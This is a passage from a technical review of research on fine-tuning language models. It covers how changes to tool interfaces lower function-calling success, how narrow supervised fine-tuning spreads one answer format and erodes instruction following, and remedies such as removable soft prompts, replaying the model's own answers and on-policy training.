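The tests covered nine open models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on all 32 interfaces, and two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, on 13. Success rates ranged from 0% to 97%. Gemma 4 12B alone covered most of that range, solving 79% of the tasks with the original tools and none with the merged tools laid out as in the example above. Each closed model's score varied by 32 points across interfaces.

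Changes to the wording of a definition usually had little effect. Nesting the arguments, deleting descriptions or reordering arguments changed the success rate by at most 4 points in every open model. Replacing tool names with codes lowered Qwen2.5 7B's score from 54% to 27%, but changed the other models' scores by no more than 3 points. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports much greater sensitivity to names. Slightly misspelling them lowered Llama 3.1 8B's share of correct tool choices from 58.1% to 37.1%, even though the descriptions were unchanged. That test allowed only one turn, whereas models in Liu and colleagues' environment could retry, which may explain part of the difference.

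Merging tools generally lowered scores more than splitting them. Combining all of a domain's tools into one lowered the open models' scores by a median of 19 points, though the effect depended heavily on how the merged tool took its arguments. Qwen3.5 27B lost only 1 point when each argument was prefixed with its operation's name, but it fell from 84% to 20% when all operations shared one `arguments` object. Gemma 4 12B scored zero with the prefixes and 76% when each operation had its own object. An engineer therefore can't pick one layout that is safe for every model.

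The older models' success rates fell most when one action took several calls. Qwen3 4B solved 77% of the tasks with the original tools, 28% with transactions and 7% with schema discovery. But it followed the transaction steps correctly for 97% of short, isolated instructions, so testing a new protocol on single calls can give a misleadingly good result.

Schema bias also appeared when the team rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, fully merging the tools lowered Qwen3.5 27B's score from 73% to 6%, although the same change had lowered it by only 1 point in the synthetic domains. In the leaderboard runs, the software dropped invalid calls without an error message or a retry. The loss may therefore be smaller than 67 points in a system that reports errors and larger than 1 point in one that doesn't.

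### The right action in the wrong form

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into seven modes:

- looping until the turn limit
- breaking the steps of a transaction
- getting stuck after a rejected call
- choosing a tool from the wrong group
- doing too few operations
- doing too many operations
- using wrong argument values

Rules assign these labels automatically. Three language models independently labelled a sample, and their majority label matched the rules' label in 77% of the cases they had enough information to judge. The labels are therefore more reliable for comparing interfaces than for explaining a single failure.

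How a model usually fails depends on the interface. Transactions usually fail because of broken steps, and schema discovery usually fails because of wrong argument values, which produce no error message. With fully merged tools, the model mostly gets stuck after a call is rejected. The environment rejected 66% of Qwen3 4B's calls in this setting, typically because the model called an original tool name when the prompt defined only the merged tool. In the order example, it would call `modify_order` instead of `execute`. The old name still appears in the merged definition as a value of `operation`, so a model can make this mistake without having learned the old interface.

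To find out how much of a loss comes from form alone, Liu and colleagues reran the tests and executed each invalid call as the action it decoded to. A call to `modify_order` would then change the order even though no such tool existed. The schema-form gap is the success that returns:

$$\text{schema-form gap} = S_{\text{invalid calls decoded}} - S_{\text{invalid calls rejected}}.$$

Qwen3 30B-A3B with fully merged tools regained 69 points, rising from 7% to about 76%, almost its score with the original tools. Nearly all of its loss came from writing the right action in the wrong form. Qwen3 4B regained 38 points and also came close to its original score.

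A small gap is harder to interpret. Gemma 4 12B had almost no gap with merged tools because it kept looping and made few invalid calls that could be decoded. When the team forced its first call to be valid, its success rose from zero to 50%, so it could do many of the tasks once it had started. The gap can also be negative. Qwen2.5 14B did 13 points worse on one merged interface when the environment executed its invalid calls, probably because a rejection gave it a chance to correct a wrong action.

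### Training on the original interface or on a mixture

To test whether training removes the bias, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on 2,000 requests from eight of the domains, using either SFT with LoRA on scripted correct calls or GRPO on the model's own attempts. They applied each method to the original interface alone and to a mixture of seven interfaces, including the original. The table gives success rates in per cent for eight of the twelve test interfaces, with training results averaged over three runs. In "Merged by domain", the model has access to all 168 operations through 12 merged tools.

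| Interface | Starting model | SFT, original | SFT, mixture | RL, original | RL, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77 | 79 | 69 | 82 | 81 |
| Fully merged | 36 | 47 | 70 | 47 | 79 |
| Merged by domain | 66 | 40 | 66 | 71 | 71 |
| Split by number range | 76 | 67 | 69 | 81 | 81 |
| No descriptions | 78 | 78 | 68 | 82 | 81 |
| Transaction | 28 | 18 | 51 | 30 | 62 |
| Reference resolution | 77 | 64 | 73 | 83 | 88 |
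| Schema discovery | 7 | 2 | 74 | 13 | 75 |

SFT on the original interface gained 2 points on that interface, so it would look successful if no other interface were tested. But it lost 26 points on the tools merged by domain and 13 on reference resolution. SFT on the mixture raised scores on the hardest interfaces but lowered them by 8 points on the original and 10 on the one without descriptions. RL lowered none of the twelve scores with either data set, and RL on the mixture produced the largest gains.

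SFT may not inherently reduce performance. The SFT examples were off-policy, and the training requests followed templates, while the test requests were long and conversational. In a separate experiment with 2,000 SFT examples, conversational wording raised average success across ten interfaces from 47.3% to 69.8%. Four SFT runs on the mixture also varied widely, scoring between 42% and 84% on the original interface. SFT on an earlier mixture improved Qwen2.5 7B's performance on every interface tested.

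The results of RL also depended on the KL penalty and on whether the environment rejected invalid calls. With an earlier mixture of six interfaces, GRPO raised schema discovery to 75% without a KL penalty but only to 25% with a small one. The starting model almost never succeeded with that interface, so it had to move far from its original behaviour, which the penalty discourages. After training on transactions alone with a small penalty, the model scored 49% on schema discovery if the environment had rejected invalid calls during training, and 8% if it had executed them. When an invalid call works as well as a valid one, the reward does little to teach the model the valid form.

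### New combinations and new kinds of change

Liu and colleagues tested transfer to unseen interfaces with SFT only. They trained on seven interface changes and measured the average gain over the starting model.

| Test interface | Change in success, points |
|---|---|
| Changes in the training data | +14.6 |
| New combinations of those changes | +8.8 |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
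| New operators | −2.4 |
| New ways of organising whole groups of tools | +1.2 |

They conclude that training fixes failures with an interface only when the data include that interface. These averages fit that conclusion well, but their smaller experiments contain exceptions. SFT on transactions alone raised success with fully merged tools from 37% to 75%, and the transaction-only RL run above raised schema discovery from 7% to 49%. Training can therefore transfer to a new kind of change, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

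Other experiments show that RL on one interface can also make a model worse at using another. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 7B on 13 tools in a text game about household tasks. The trained model succeeded in 55.6% of games, and in 54.3% after they renamed every tool and argument. When they merged the 13 tools into 5, it succeeded in 2.7%, compared with 13.5% for the starting model. Models trained with a related method sometimes invented tool names, such as `GoTo` when the old tool was `Go` and the new one was `ReceptacleControl`.

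The harness, the code that presents tools and feedback to the model, made a large difference. When it gave fuller descriptions and listed the currently usable tools after every step, the GRPO model still succeeded in 53.0% of games after the merge. Liu and colleagues' RL runs may have held up better because they covered 111 operations in eight domains, which makes it harder for a model to rely on a few memorised names.

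*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (Lv, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT and RL directly, and its results support the idea that SFT ties a model more closely to familiar tool names. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on 12 tools for looking up places and prices. They then kept the name of a ticket-price tool, changed its description to forbid using it for ticket prices, and added a new tool for that purpose. The starting model called the old tool 1.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% after SFT and 4.8% after RL. The change lowered the SFT model's accuracy from about 82% to 41% and the RL model's from 91% to 64%, so RL reduced the problem but did not remove it.

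Results for larger agent systems are also mixed. In *OpenForgeRL* (2026), a model trained in one harness improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two harnesses it had not seen. Training in all three raised the gains in those two to 9.5 and 20.3 points, but they were no longer new to the model. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links training across many harness configurations to better instruction following and interface handling. But *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) found no significant gain over SFT on the held-out harness.

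### Changing an API after fine-tuning

When a company replaces an API with one that can do the same things, engineers can keep the old tool definitions in the prompt and translate the model's calls in code, much as Liu and colleagues' program does. The company then avoids retraining the model but has to maintain the translation code.

If the model has to use the new definitions, the kind of change matters more than the number of schema lines that differ. Renaming is usually less risky than merging tools or adding dependent steps. Adding tools can also hurt performance. Qwen3 4B's score dropped from 77% to 71% when it was given all 168 tools instead of those for one domain. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) also found that extra tools with overlapping descriptions did more damage than renamed arguments or outdated examples.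 The paper examined 11 real changes to the Notion and Stripe APIs. Six altered documentation or arguments, three resembled the addition of similar tools, and two were larger restructurings. That sample is too small to show how common each kind is.

Specific error messages can help a model correct many failed tool calls without further training. Chattopadhyay and colleagues validated each call from Qwen3.5 9B and, if it was invalid, sent the model the specific errors and asked for a corrected call. On 200 tasks with altered tools, accuracy rose from 58.0% to 80.5%. In a separate run, simply asking again raised it only from 59.0% to 61.0%. The method works only for mistakes the validator can detect, which excludes valid calls to a tool that now does something else.

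If the company does retrain, it should include the new interface in the data and keep testing the old one while both are in use. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the main training comparison used one 4-billion-parameter model and invented domains. When Liu and colleagues tested their RL-trained model on existing benchmarks, it gained an average of only 3 points on interfaces from the mixture and 0.3 on others. They also didn't start from a model already specialised for one API, which might be harder to adapt to another.

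The company can measure the effect on its own model with a fairly small test. In the synthetic domains, about 100 tasks per interface ranked the interfaces much as the full set did (rank correlation 0.81). The tasks should be complete requests from the company's own users. Any earlier calls in the conversation should use the new format, because Liu and colleagues found that models copy old tool names from their history.

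## How narrow fine-tuning spreads one answer format to every request

Training a model on one format can also bring that format into answers where nobody wants it. Suppose someone asks the ticket tagger for the capital of Portugal and gets this:

`{"category": "other", "reason": "asks for a capital city"}`

In format specialization, a narrowly fine-tuned model uses one answer format even for unrelated requests. That format includes more than brackets and field names. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) also count the answer's language, typical length and style, punctuation and capitalization.

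Format specialization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. A specialized tagger may tag new tickets perfectly. Specialization also differs from loss of knowledge. A model that had lost the capital of Portugal might answer in an ordinary sentence but name the wrong city, whereas the tagger above may still store the correct answer, Lisbon. A single tag doesn't show whether the tagger has kept this fact, because a model that had both specialized and lost the fact could produce the same text.

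### "True" and "False" as answers to trivia questions

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a multilingual base model with 13 billion parameters, on a data set called RTE. Each example has two sentences, and the model has to write "True" if the first implies the second and "False" if it doesn't. During training, they tested the model on trivia questions, each preceded by one worked example showing the expected answer format. After 300 steps, 90% of its answers to the trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, more than 99% of its answers to English–German translation requests were also "True" or "False". When asked to summarize a news report about a Formula 1 race, the fine-tuned model wrote "True".

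After fine-tuning, the model answered only 0.15% of trivia questions correctly, down from 17.6%, and its scores on two translation and two summarization tasks fell to zero. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 73% on another test of whether one sentence follows from another, a task close to the one it was trained on.

The unwanted format can also be a language. When the team trained the same model to translate English into French, its score for translating into German dropped from 8.8 to 0.2 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. The score probably dropped because the model kept writing French.

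Simple arithmetic shows why the format takes over so quickly. The loss on one RTE example splits exactly into two terms:

$$-\log P(\text{right label}) = -\log P(\text{either label}) - \log P(\text{right label} \mid \text{either label}).$$

Suppose the untrained model gives the two labels a combined probability of 0.001, split evenly. The first term is then 6.9 and the second is 0.69. Training reduces the first term by making both labels more likely, whatever the sentences mean, so all the examples move the weights in much the same direction. Reducing the second term requires favouring "True" on some examples and "False" on others, and those updates partly cancel.

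Wang and colleagues tested this by shuffling the labels, which keeps the format but breaks the link between sentences and answers. They compared the gradient, which determines how a training step changes the weights, on the real and shuffled data. At the start the two gradients pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity near 1, so the first steps taught the model little except the format. After 400 steps the similarity had fallen to about 0.2, and by then nearly all the trivia answers were "True" or "False".

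The gradients show when the model learns the format, but they don't fully explain why it uses the format everywhere. One probable reason is that every training prompt requires the same kind of answer, so a model that always writes a label gets the same loss as one that writes a label only when the prompt requires it. Adding a worked example to every training prompt still left the trivia score at only 0.03%. Those examples always showed the same two labels, so the model could ignore them without increasing its loss.

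A fine-tuned model can fall back on its training format even when the prompt makes no specific request. *Delta Activations* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B models, each fine-tuned on a single domain, with a template that contained no real instruction. Most of their outputs were generic, but the model trained on code sometimes started writing a function to test for prime numbers.

### A soft prompt that can be removed

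Wang and colleagues' remedy, ProMoT, trains the format into parameters that an engineer can later remove. The first stage freezes the model's weights and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the input. These vectors lie in the same space as those that represent ordinary tokens, but they don't correspond to actual words. The second stage freezes the soft prompt, leaves it in place, and trains the model. Because the prompt already produces the format, the model's weights need to change less to produce it. The engineer keeps the prompt for the trained task and removes it for everything else.

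mT5 scored 92.8% on RTE with ProMoT and 92.1% with standard fine-tuning. With the soft prompt removed, the ProMoT model answered 17.6% of the trivia questions correctly, the same as before training. Training on French raised the German translation score from 8.8 to 15.5. When Wang and colleagues trained the soft prompt and the model together, the trivia score dropped to 0.75%, so the order of the stages matters. The protection was incomplete, since training on RTE still lowered the German score from 8.8 to 3.7.

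It is less clear that the soft prompt stores mainly the format. On RTE, the soft prompt alone reached 91.3%, so it must have learned most of the task as well. That left little to learn in the second stage, and smaller changes to the weights might explain part of the benefit. The model had also never been instruction-tuned and was weak at most of these tasks from the start, so the results are weak evidence of how much a capable assistant would lose.

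### Three assistants trained on short factual answers

*InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) measured the damage in three instruction-tuned models, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Phi-4-mini. Each model was fine-tuned on 9,600 question–answer pairs from technical documents about energy and engineering, and separately on 9,600 pairs from biomedical articles published after the models' release. Each run updated all the model's weights in a single pass of 300 steps. The example answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340.

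The table gives averages over the six combinations of model and domain. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, and HumanEval+ tests short programs by running them.

| Benchmark | Change in accuracy, points | Smallest and largest change | Median words, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | −33.3, −61.7 | 190, 20 |
| MATH-500 | −28.0 | −5.0, −45.0 | 242, 42 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | −36.0 | −15.6, −70.0 | 122, 54 |
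| HumanEval+ | −30.5 | −6.2, −51.6 | 46, 23 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | +2.8, −2.1 | no text generated |

In the worst case for IFEval, fine-tuning raised SmolLM3's accuracy on the biomedical questions by 21 points but lowered its IFEval score from 71% to 9%.

One IFEval prompt asks for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter without capitals. After the biomedical training, it wrote only "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The capital P breaks the lowercase rule, and one sentence is too short for a letter. IFEval detects only the capital, so the same sentence in lowercase would have passed.

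On BIG-Bench Hard, the share of answers from which the scoring program could extract no result rose from 6% to 45%. Accuracy on the readable answers fell from 75.7% (1,154 of 1,524) to 63.5% (571 of 899). If the fine-tuned models had kept the original accuracy on readable answers, they would have got about 681 right. By this estimate, unreadable answers account for roughly four-fifths of the 583 correct answers lost, though the answers that could still be read may come from easier tasks. The remaining fifth may not reflect a loss of reasoning ability. The prompts show the model how to work step by step, and a model that now tends to give short answers may skip steps it needs.

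A model can also improve at its new task while getting worse at following constraints on it. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports this for MathIF, where each question combines a math problem with a condition such as using only lowercase letters. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct solutions from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model stopped following the conditions.

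### Why short answers do not explain the whole loss

Shi and colleagues compared 60 fine-tuned models, trained by ten different methods, and found that those with shorter answers had generally lost more accuracy. The rank correlation between answer length and change in accuracy ranged from 0.77 for IFEval to 0.84 for BIG-Bench Hard across three benchmarks. Missed minimum word counts do not seem to be the main reason, since a one-sentence answer can also fail by leaving out a required element such as a postscript. Standard fine-tuning lowered the pass rate on IFEval's length constraints by only 11 points, from 59% to 48%, but lowered it from 90% to 35% on formats such as lists and sections, and from 90% to 13% on set opening or closing phrases.

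Answers much longer than the original were also more likely to fail. Among the IFEval prompts that the starting model had answered correctly, the fine-tuned models failed 70% of the time when their answer was less than a quarter of the original length, 20% when its length was within about 25% of the original, and 49% when it was longer than that range. The training method also seems to matter, even among answers close to the original length. In that group, models from standard fine-tuning failed on 43% of prompts, though this figure comes from only 28 answers, and models trained with the replay method described below failed on 10%.

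Larger models provide further evidence that answers can get much shorter without a similar drop in instruction following. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) trained seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. With legal data, SFT made Gemma models 39% less verbose and Llama models 36% less verbose, but instruction following fell by only 2.9% in Gemma, compared with 13.5% in Llama. Qwen's answers barely shortened, and its instruction following fell by 2.1%. These are relative changes, not percentage points. The losses in instruction following showed no consistent link with model size, but they were much smaller than in the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models above. Half the training data consisted of general examples, which may have helped, though removing them had mixed effects across the skills tested.

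Answer length is therefore a useful warning sign and easy to measure, but restoring it would not necessarily restore the model's ability to follow instructions. A company could make its model write longer answers that still lack the requested headings.

### Replaying the starting model's own answers

Shi and colleagues' remedy keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on requests outside the new domain. Before fine-tuning, the starting model answers 9,600 general instructions, covering instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation. The software saves these answers without checking whether they are right. Each training step then uses 32 domain examples and 32 saved answers, and reduces the loss

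$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,z)}\left[\frac{1}{|z|}\sum_{t=1}^{|z|}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid r, z_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The first term is the usual SFT loss on the new facts, averaged over the tokens of each answer. In the second term, $r$ is a general instruction, $z$ is the saved answer, and $z_{<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$. The starting model's probabilities are $p_0$, and those of the model in training are $p_\theta$. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.25.

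The second term compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position in a saved answer. In an invented example, the starting model gave "dear" a probability of 0.90 as the first word of the lowercase letter, and training on short answers has lowered it to 0.30. The gradient for that word's score is the new probability minus the old one, −0.60, so the next step raises the score. The gradient is zero where the two models' probabilities match.

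The KL penalty in RLVR also keeps a model close to an earlier copy of itself, but it applies to prompts from the training task. Here the penalty applies to other requests, so it constrains how the model answers domain questions only indirectly, through shared weights.

Forgetting, the average decline over the five benchmarks with any gains counted as zero, fell from 28.1 points under standard fine-tuning to 2.4. The decline on IFEval fell from 44.9 points to 2.6, and answers to its prompts kept 85% of their original length. The models gained 15.5 points on questions about the new facts, compared with 15.2 under standard fine-tuning. LoRA reduced forgetting to 13.7 points, but models trained with it gained only 5.1 points on the new facts.

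The replay method balanced learning and forgetting better than seven other methods in all six settings. Its lead over the strongest alternative was larger than sampling error could explain for all three models on the biomedical data, but for none on the engineering data. Shi and colleagues used the same learning rate for every full fine-tuning run, so a lower one might have narrowed the gap.

The method takes fairly little compute. Training on the biomedical data took at most 2.2 GPU-hours per model, and a company can reuse the saved answers for later domains. But the saved instructions covered the same broad skills as the benchmarks. Nobody has tested whether the method also protects skills missing from the replay data, such as handling long documents or refusing dangerous requests.

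### Domain answers, unprompted text and another author's answers

Shi and colleagues propose that training a model on short factual answers makes it terse in all its assistant replies, which breaks instruction following and step-by-step reasoning. If they are right, the penalty should work best on text where the model is acting as an assistant. To test this, they varied the replayed text and kept the domain data and number of training steps the same.

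| Text used to hold the model in place | Change on IFEval, points | IFEval answer length, share of original | Average forgetting, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | 0.11 | 28.1 |
| The short domain answers | −43.3 | 0.19 | 20.6 |
| Unprompted text from the starting model | −14.2 | 0.62 | 9.2 |
| Another author's answers to general instructions | −7.4 | 0.74 | 7.5 |
| Own answers to general instructions, saved tokens only | −4.0 | 0.82 | 3.1 |
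| Own answers to general instructions, full probabilities | −2.6 | 0.85 | 2.4 |

All these models learned roughly the same amount, between 14.0 and 15.7 points, so the differences come almost entirely from forgetting.

Applying the penalty to the domain answers barely improved IFEval scores. This fits the proposed mechanism, because training is meant to change the model's behavior on those answers. But the domain answers contain only about a tenth as many tokens as the replayed assistant answers, so the amount of text may explain part of the difference.

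The unprompted text gives a fairer comparison, because it had the same number of tokens. The model generates it from only a beginning-of-text marker, with no instruction or chat template. This text prevented about two-thirds of the IFEval loss, so a model's own writing offers some protection even outside a conversation. Answers to instructions protected the model better in all six settings, and in four the advantage was larger than sampling error could explain.

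The idea of replaying unprompted text comes from *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and Qiu, 2026). They found that self-generated samples nearly eliminated forgetting unless the model had little spare capacity. Shi and colleagues' weaker result doesn't contradict this, because they used the same sampling method but not the rest of the training recipe. For instruction-tuned models, Marek's team trained for five passes and tried penalty weights of 1, 3 and 10, while Shi's team trained for one pass with a weight of 0.25.

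The instruction data set came with answers by another author. They are proper assistant answers to the same instructions, but training on them caused an average of 7.5 points of forgetting, compared with 3.1 for the starting model's own answers under the same loss. On MATH-500, the model trained on them kept its original answer length and still lost 4.3 points. General instructions are therefore not enough to limit forgetting, at least with these answers, and who wrote the answers also matters. This may be because the answers differed in style or in quality, which the experiment can't separate.

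Matching the starting model's full probabilities worked only slightly better than ordinary SFT on its saved answers. A company could therefore get most of the benefit with standard fine-tuning software by having the starting model answer a few thousand general instructions and mixing those answers into the training data at a lower weight.

### Training data that include format instructions

Varying the formats that training prompts ask for is another way to keep a model flexible. Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models*, using models that answer questions about images. Developers build such a model by attaching an image encoder to a language model and fine-tuning the combination. The study used Llama 2 Chat 7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the language models.

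Shiono and colleagues collected 5,000 images and had GPT-4 write a question and two answers for each. One answer followed an added instruction about the output format, taken from IFEval, and the other did not. They trained some models on the questions with the instruction and its matching answer, and others on the plain questions and answers. They tested all the models on text classification tasks that specified which labels to use. Some prompts used natural labels, such as "positive" for a favourable film review. Others used meaningless labels such as "foo", or swapped "positive" and "negative", so that a model could score well only by following the prompt.

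A prompt about a favourable movie review allowed only the word "positive" or "negative". A model trained without format instructions answered "The sentiment of the movie review is positive", which gives the right label in the wrong form. Specialization makes answers longer here, but it made them shorter in Shi and colleagues' experiments. In both cases the model drifts towards the usual form of its training answers.

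The main score, F1, combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the label's words that appear in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer's words that appear in the label. The scoring program ignores "the", so if the label is "positive", the answer "the movie review is positive" has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4. Models trained with format instructions had higher F1 scores than those trained without them, whether the training used images or only their captions. But in this first comparison, all but one of the fine-tuned models scored below the original language model, so the format instructions usually reduced the drop in F1 but didn't eliminate it.

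Adding a small share of such examples was enough to raise F1 for both language models. Shiono and colleagues added their 5,000 to a widely used set of about 150,000 image examples that contains no explicit format instructions, so the additions made up about 3% of the mixture. With Llama 3.1, recall hardly changed, from 66.9% to 67.4%, so most of the gain probably came from the model dropping the extra words. With Llama 2, recall rose from 49.9% to 59.8%, so the model also gave the required label more often. Scores on a general image benchmark fell by 1 point for Llama 2 and rose by 3.6 for Llama 3.1.

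These results fit the earlier explanation of why worked examples failed to protect mT5. A model can reduce the loss without using the format request when every prompt calls for "True" or "False", but not when the requested format varies. The added data helped even though 17% of the answers in a hand check of 100 examples failed to follow their own format instruction.

### Generated answers and likelihood scores

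The stable MMLU scores in Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that the models kept their knowledge and only got worse at expressing it properly. But part of the contrast with the other four benchmarks comes from the scoring method. Those benchmarks required the model to write an answer, whereas on MMLU the scoring program computed the probability of each of the four options at the answer position and took the most probable one as the model's choice.

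Likelihood scoring can't detect format specialization. Suppose the ticket tagger, given an exam question, assigns a probability of 0.998 to an opening brace, 0.001 to the right option and 0.0002 to each wrong option. Likelihood scoring counts the question as correct because the right option is more probable than the wrong ones, although a user who asked the model that question would almost certainly get a ticket tag.

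A stable likelihood score shows that the model can still rank the right option above the others about as often as before. MMLU doesn't test whether a model can solve a long mathematics problem or write a working program, so a stable score doesn't show that the model has kept those skills. The comparison changes the content of the test as well as the scoring. Scoring the same multiple-choice questions both ways, before and after training, would separate the two effects.

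Likelihood scores can fall too. When SmolLM3 was trained on the other author's answers to general instructions, its MMLU score dropped from 59.3% to 41.1% in one domain and 47.0% in the other. Many of those answers began with an empty reasoning block, and the model had started to copy it. Shi and colleagues removed the blocks and retrained the model, but its MMLU scores didn't recover, and the cause remains unknown.

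Trying to restore a lost ability gives stronger evidence about what the model has forgotten. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had stopped writing French, but for some time it could still use French text to predict the English that followed. Its internal representations of French deteriorated only after about 100 steps. The model recovered French immediately if French text returned to the training data before that point, but relearned it much less readily afterwards.

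Zhang, Cao and colleagues found a similar sequence in an older experiment on Llama 2, reported in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024). They fine-tuned the base model on instructions for ten passes, then trained copies saved at different stages on ordinary web text to restore their original style. Copies from the early passes recovered to match or exceed the base model's scores on MMLU and a science test. Copies from the late passes improved but still scored clearly lower than the base model.

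A drop in generated answers can therefore mean that training has suppressed an ability or begun to destroy it. Shi and colleagues' models made only one pass through their data, which suggests suppression, but step counts don't transfer reliably between such different models and data. Replay prevented the decline rather than reversing one that had already happened, so its success doesn't settle the question either.

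Gains in scores on generated answers also need careful interpretation. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that when supervised fine-tuning improved small models' mathematics scores, most of the gain came from matching the expected answer format, not from better reasoning.

If the company's tagger answers a request for a summary with tags, an engineer could write the first few words of an ordinary summary into the assistant's turn and let the model continue. A good continuation would show that the model can still summarize, although users who send a normal request will keep getting tags. If the continuation is poor, the model might still be able to summarize, so the engineer could then train a copy briefly on a few hundred general requests and see how quickly the summaries return.

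## Whether supervised fine-tuning must erode instruction following

The models that stopped following instructions in these experiments had learned from answers that people or other models wrote. Several research groups argue that SFT erodes earlier abilities because such examples are off-policy, and that a model trained on its own fresh answers could learn the same task with little loss of those abilities. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, SFT lowered scores for general ability by 33.2 points on average. If off-policy data is the cause, a company with a file of staff-written ticket tags needs another training method; otherwise, a lower learning rate might be enough.

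The argument has four steps:

1. At the same gain on the new task, SFT loses more earlier ability than reinforcement learning does.
2. The loss depends on how far training moves the model's answers on the new task from those of the starting model.
3. On-policy training finds a solution near the starting model, while SFT pulls the model to wherever its examples lie.
4. Off-policy data is therefore the cause, and fresh text from the model is the cure.

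### How far training moves the model

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5 3B, using mathematics, chemistry questions and tool calls as the new tasks. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a pass/fail reward and no KL penalty. The comparison uses the best trade-offs between the new task and an average over six older benchmarks, taken from dozens of models trained with different settings for each method. Reinforcement learning improved the new task and left the average almost unchanged, whereas SFT improved the new task only as the average fell. IFEval was one of the six benchmarks, but the paper gives no separate scores for it.

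A much smaller experiment, which could be repeated about 500 times per method, tested what the forgetting depends on. A small network first learned to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so the network could get every picture right in many different ways. It was then trained on the digits alone and tested for how much of the clothing task it forgot. The KL divergence between the network before and after this training, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The relationship between KL divergence and forgetting followed the same curve for SFT and reinforcement learning. No measure of changed weights accounted for more than 58% of the variation. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

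A short calculation shows why reinforcement learning might stay close. Let $p$ be the starting model, $S$ the set of right answers to a prompt, and $q$ any model that always answers correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log p(S).$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The first is zero only if $q$ gives the right answers the same relative probabilities as the starting model does. Suppose the ticket tagger's starting model gives "charged after cancelling the subscription" a probability of 0.3, "billed after cancellation" 0.1, and unacceptable reasons the remaining 0.6. Dropping the bad reasons and rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, with a divergence of 0.92 from the starting model. If the staff always write "billed after cancellation", SFT trains the model toward a probability of 1 for that phrase, with a divergence of 2.30, even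 though both models would pass every check.

Reinforcement learning samples from the model and strengthens what passes, so it tends towards the closer solution. *RL's Razor* includes a proof that it converges there, but the proof assumes a well-behaved set of possible models, which neural networks don't generally form. It also concerns divergence averaged over the trained model's text, while the best predictor of forgetting averaged over the starting model's. (In the digit experiment the two predicted almost equally well.)

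A comparison on the chemistry questions supports the idea that fresh samples help a model retain what it knew. One method trained only on correct answers sampled from the current model, and it retained about as much as GRPO. Another trained on right and wrong answers collected elsewhere, and it forgot roughly as much as SFT. Penalties for wrong answers therefore don't explain the difference.

However, one result from the digit experiment counts against the strong form of the claim. The researchers computed labels that were always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's own probabilities. The network forgot less after SFT on these labels than after reinforcement learning. The labels stayed fixed throughout training, which suggests that fixed data can be safe if it is close enough to the starting model.

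### Own answers, saved once or refreshed

The same idea failed in language models. In *Retaining by Doing* (2026, first released in October 2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: following IFEval-style constraints, answering MMLU questions, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Ordinary SFT used answers from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Self-SFT used the starting model's own answers, sampled once before training and filtered for correctness. The table gives the average drop on other tasks, in points, for the two smallest models.

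| Model and training | Constraints | MMLU | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, SFT | 26.2 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 | 34.6 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, SFT | 6.2 | 11.9 | 29.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 14.0 | 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

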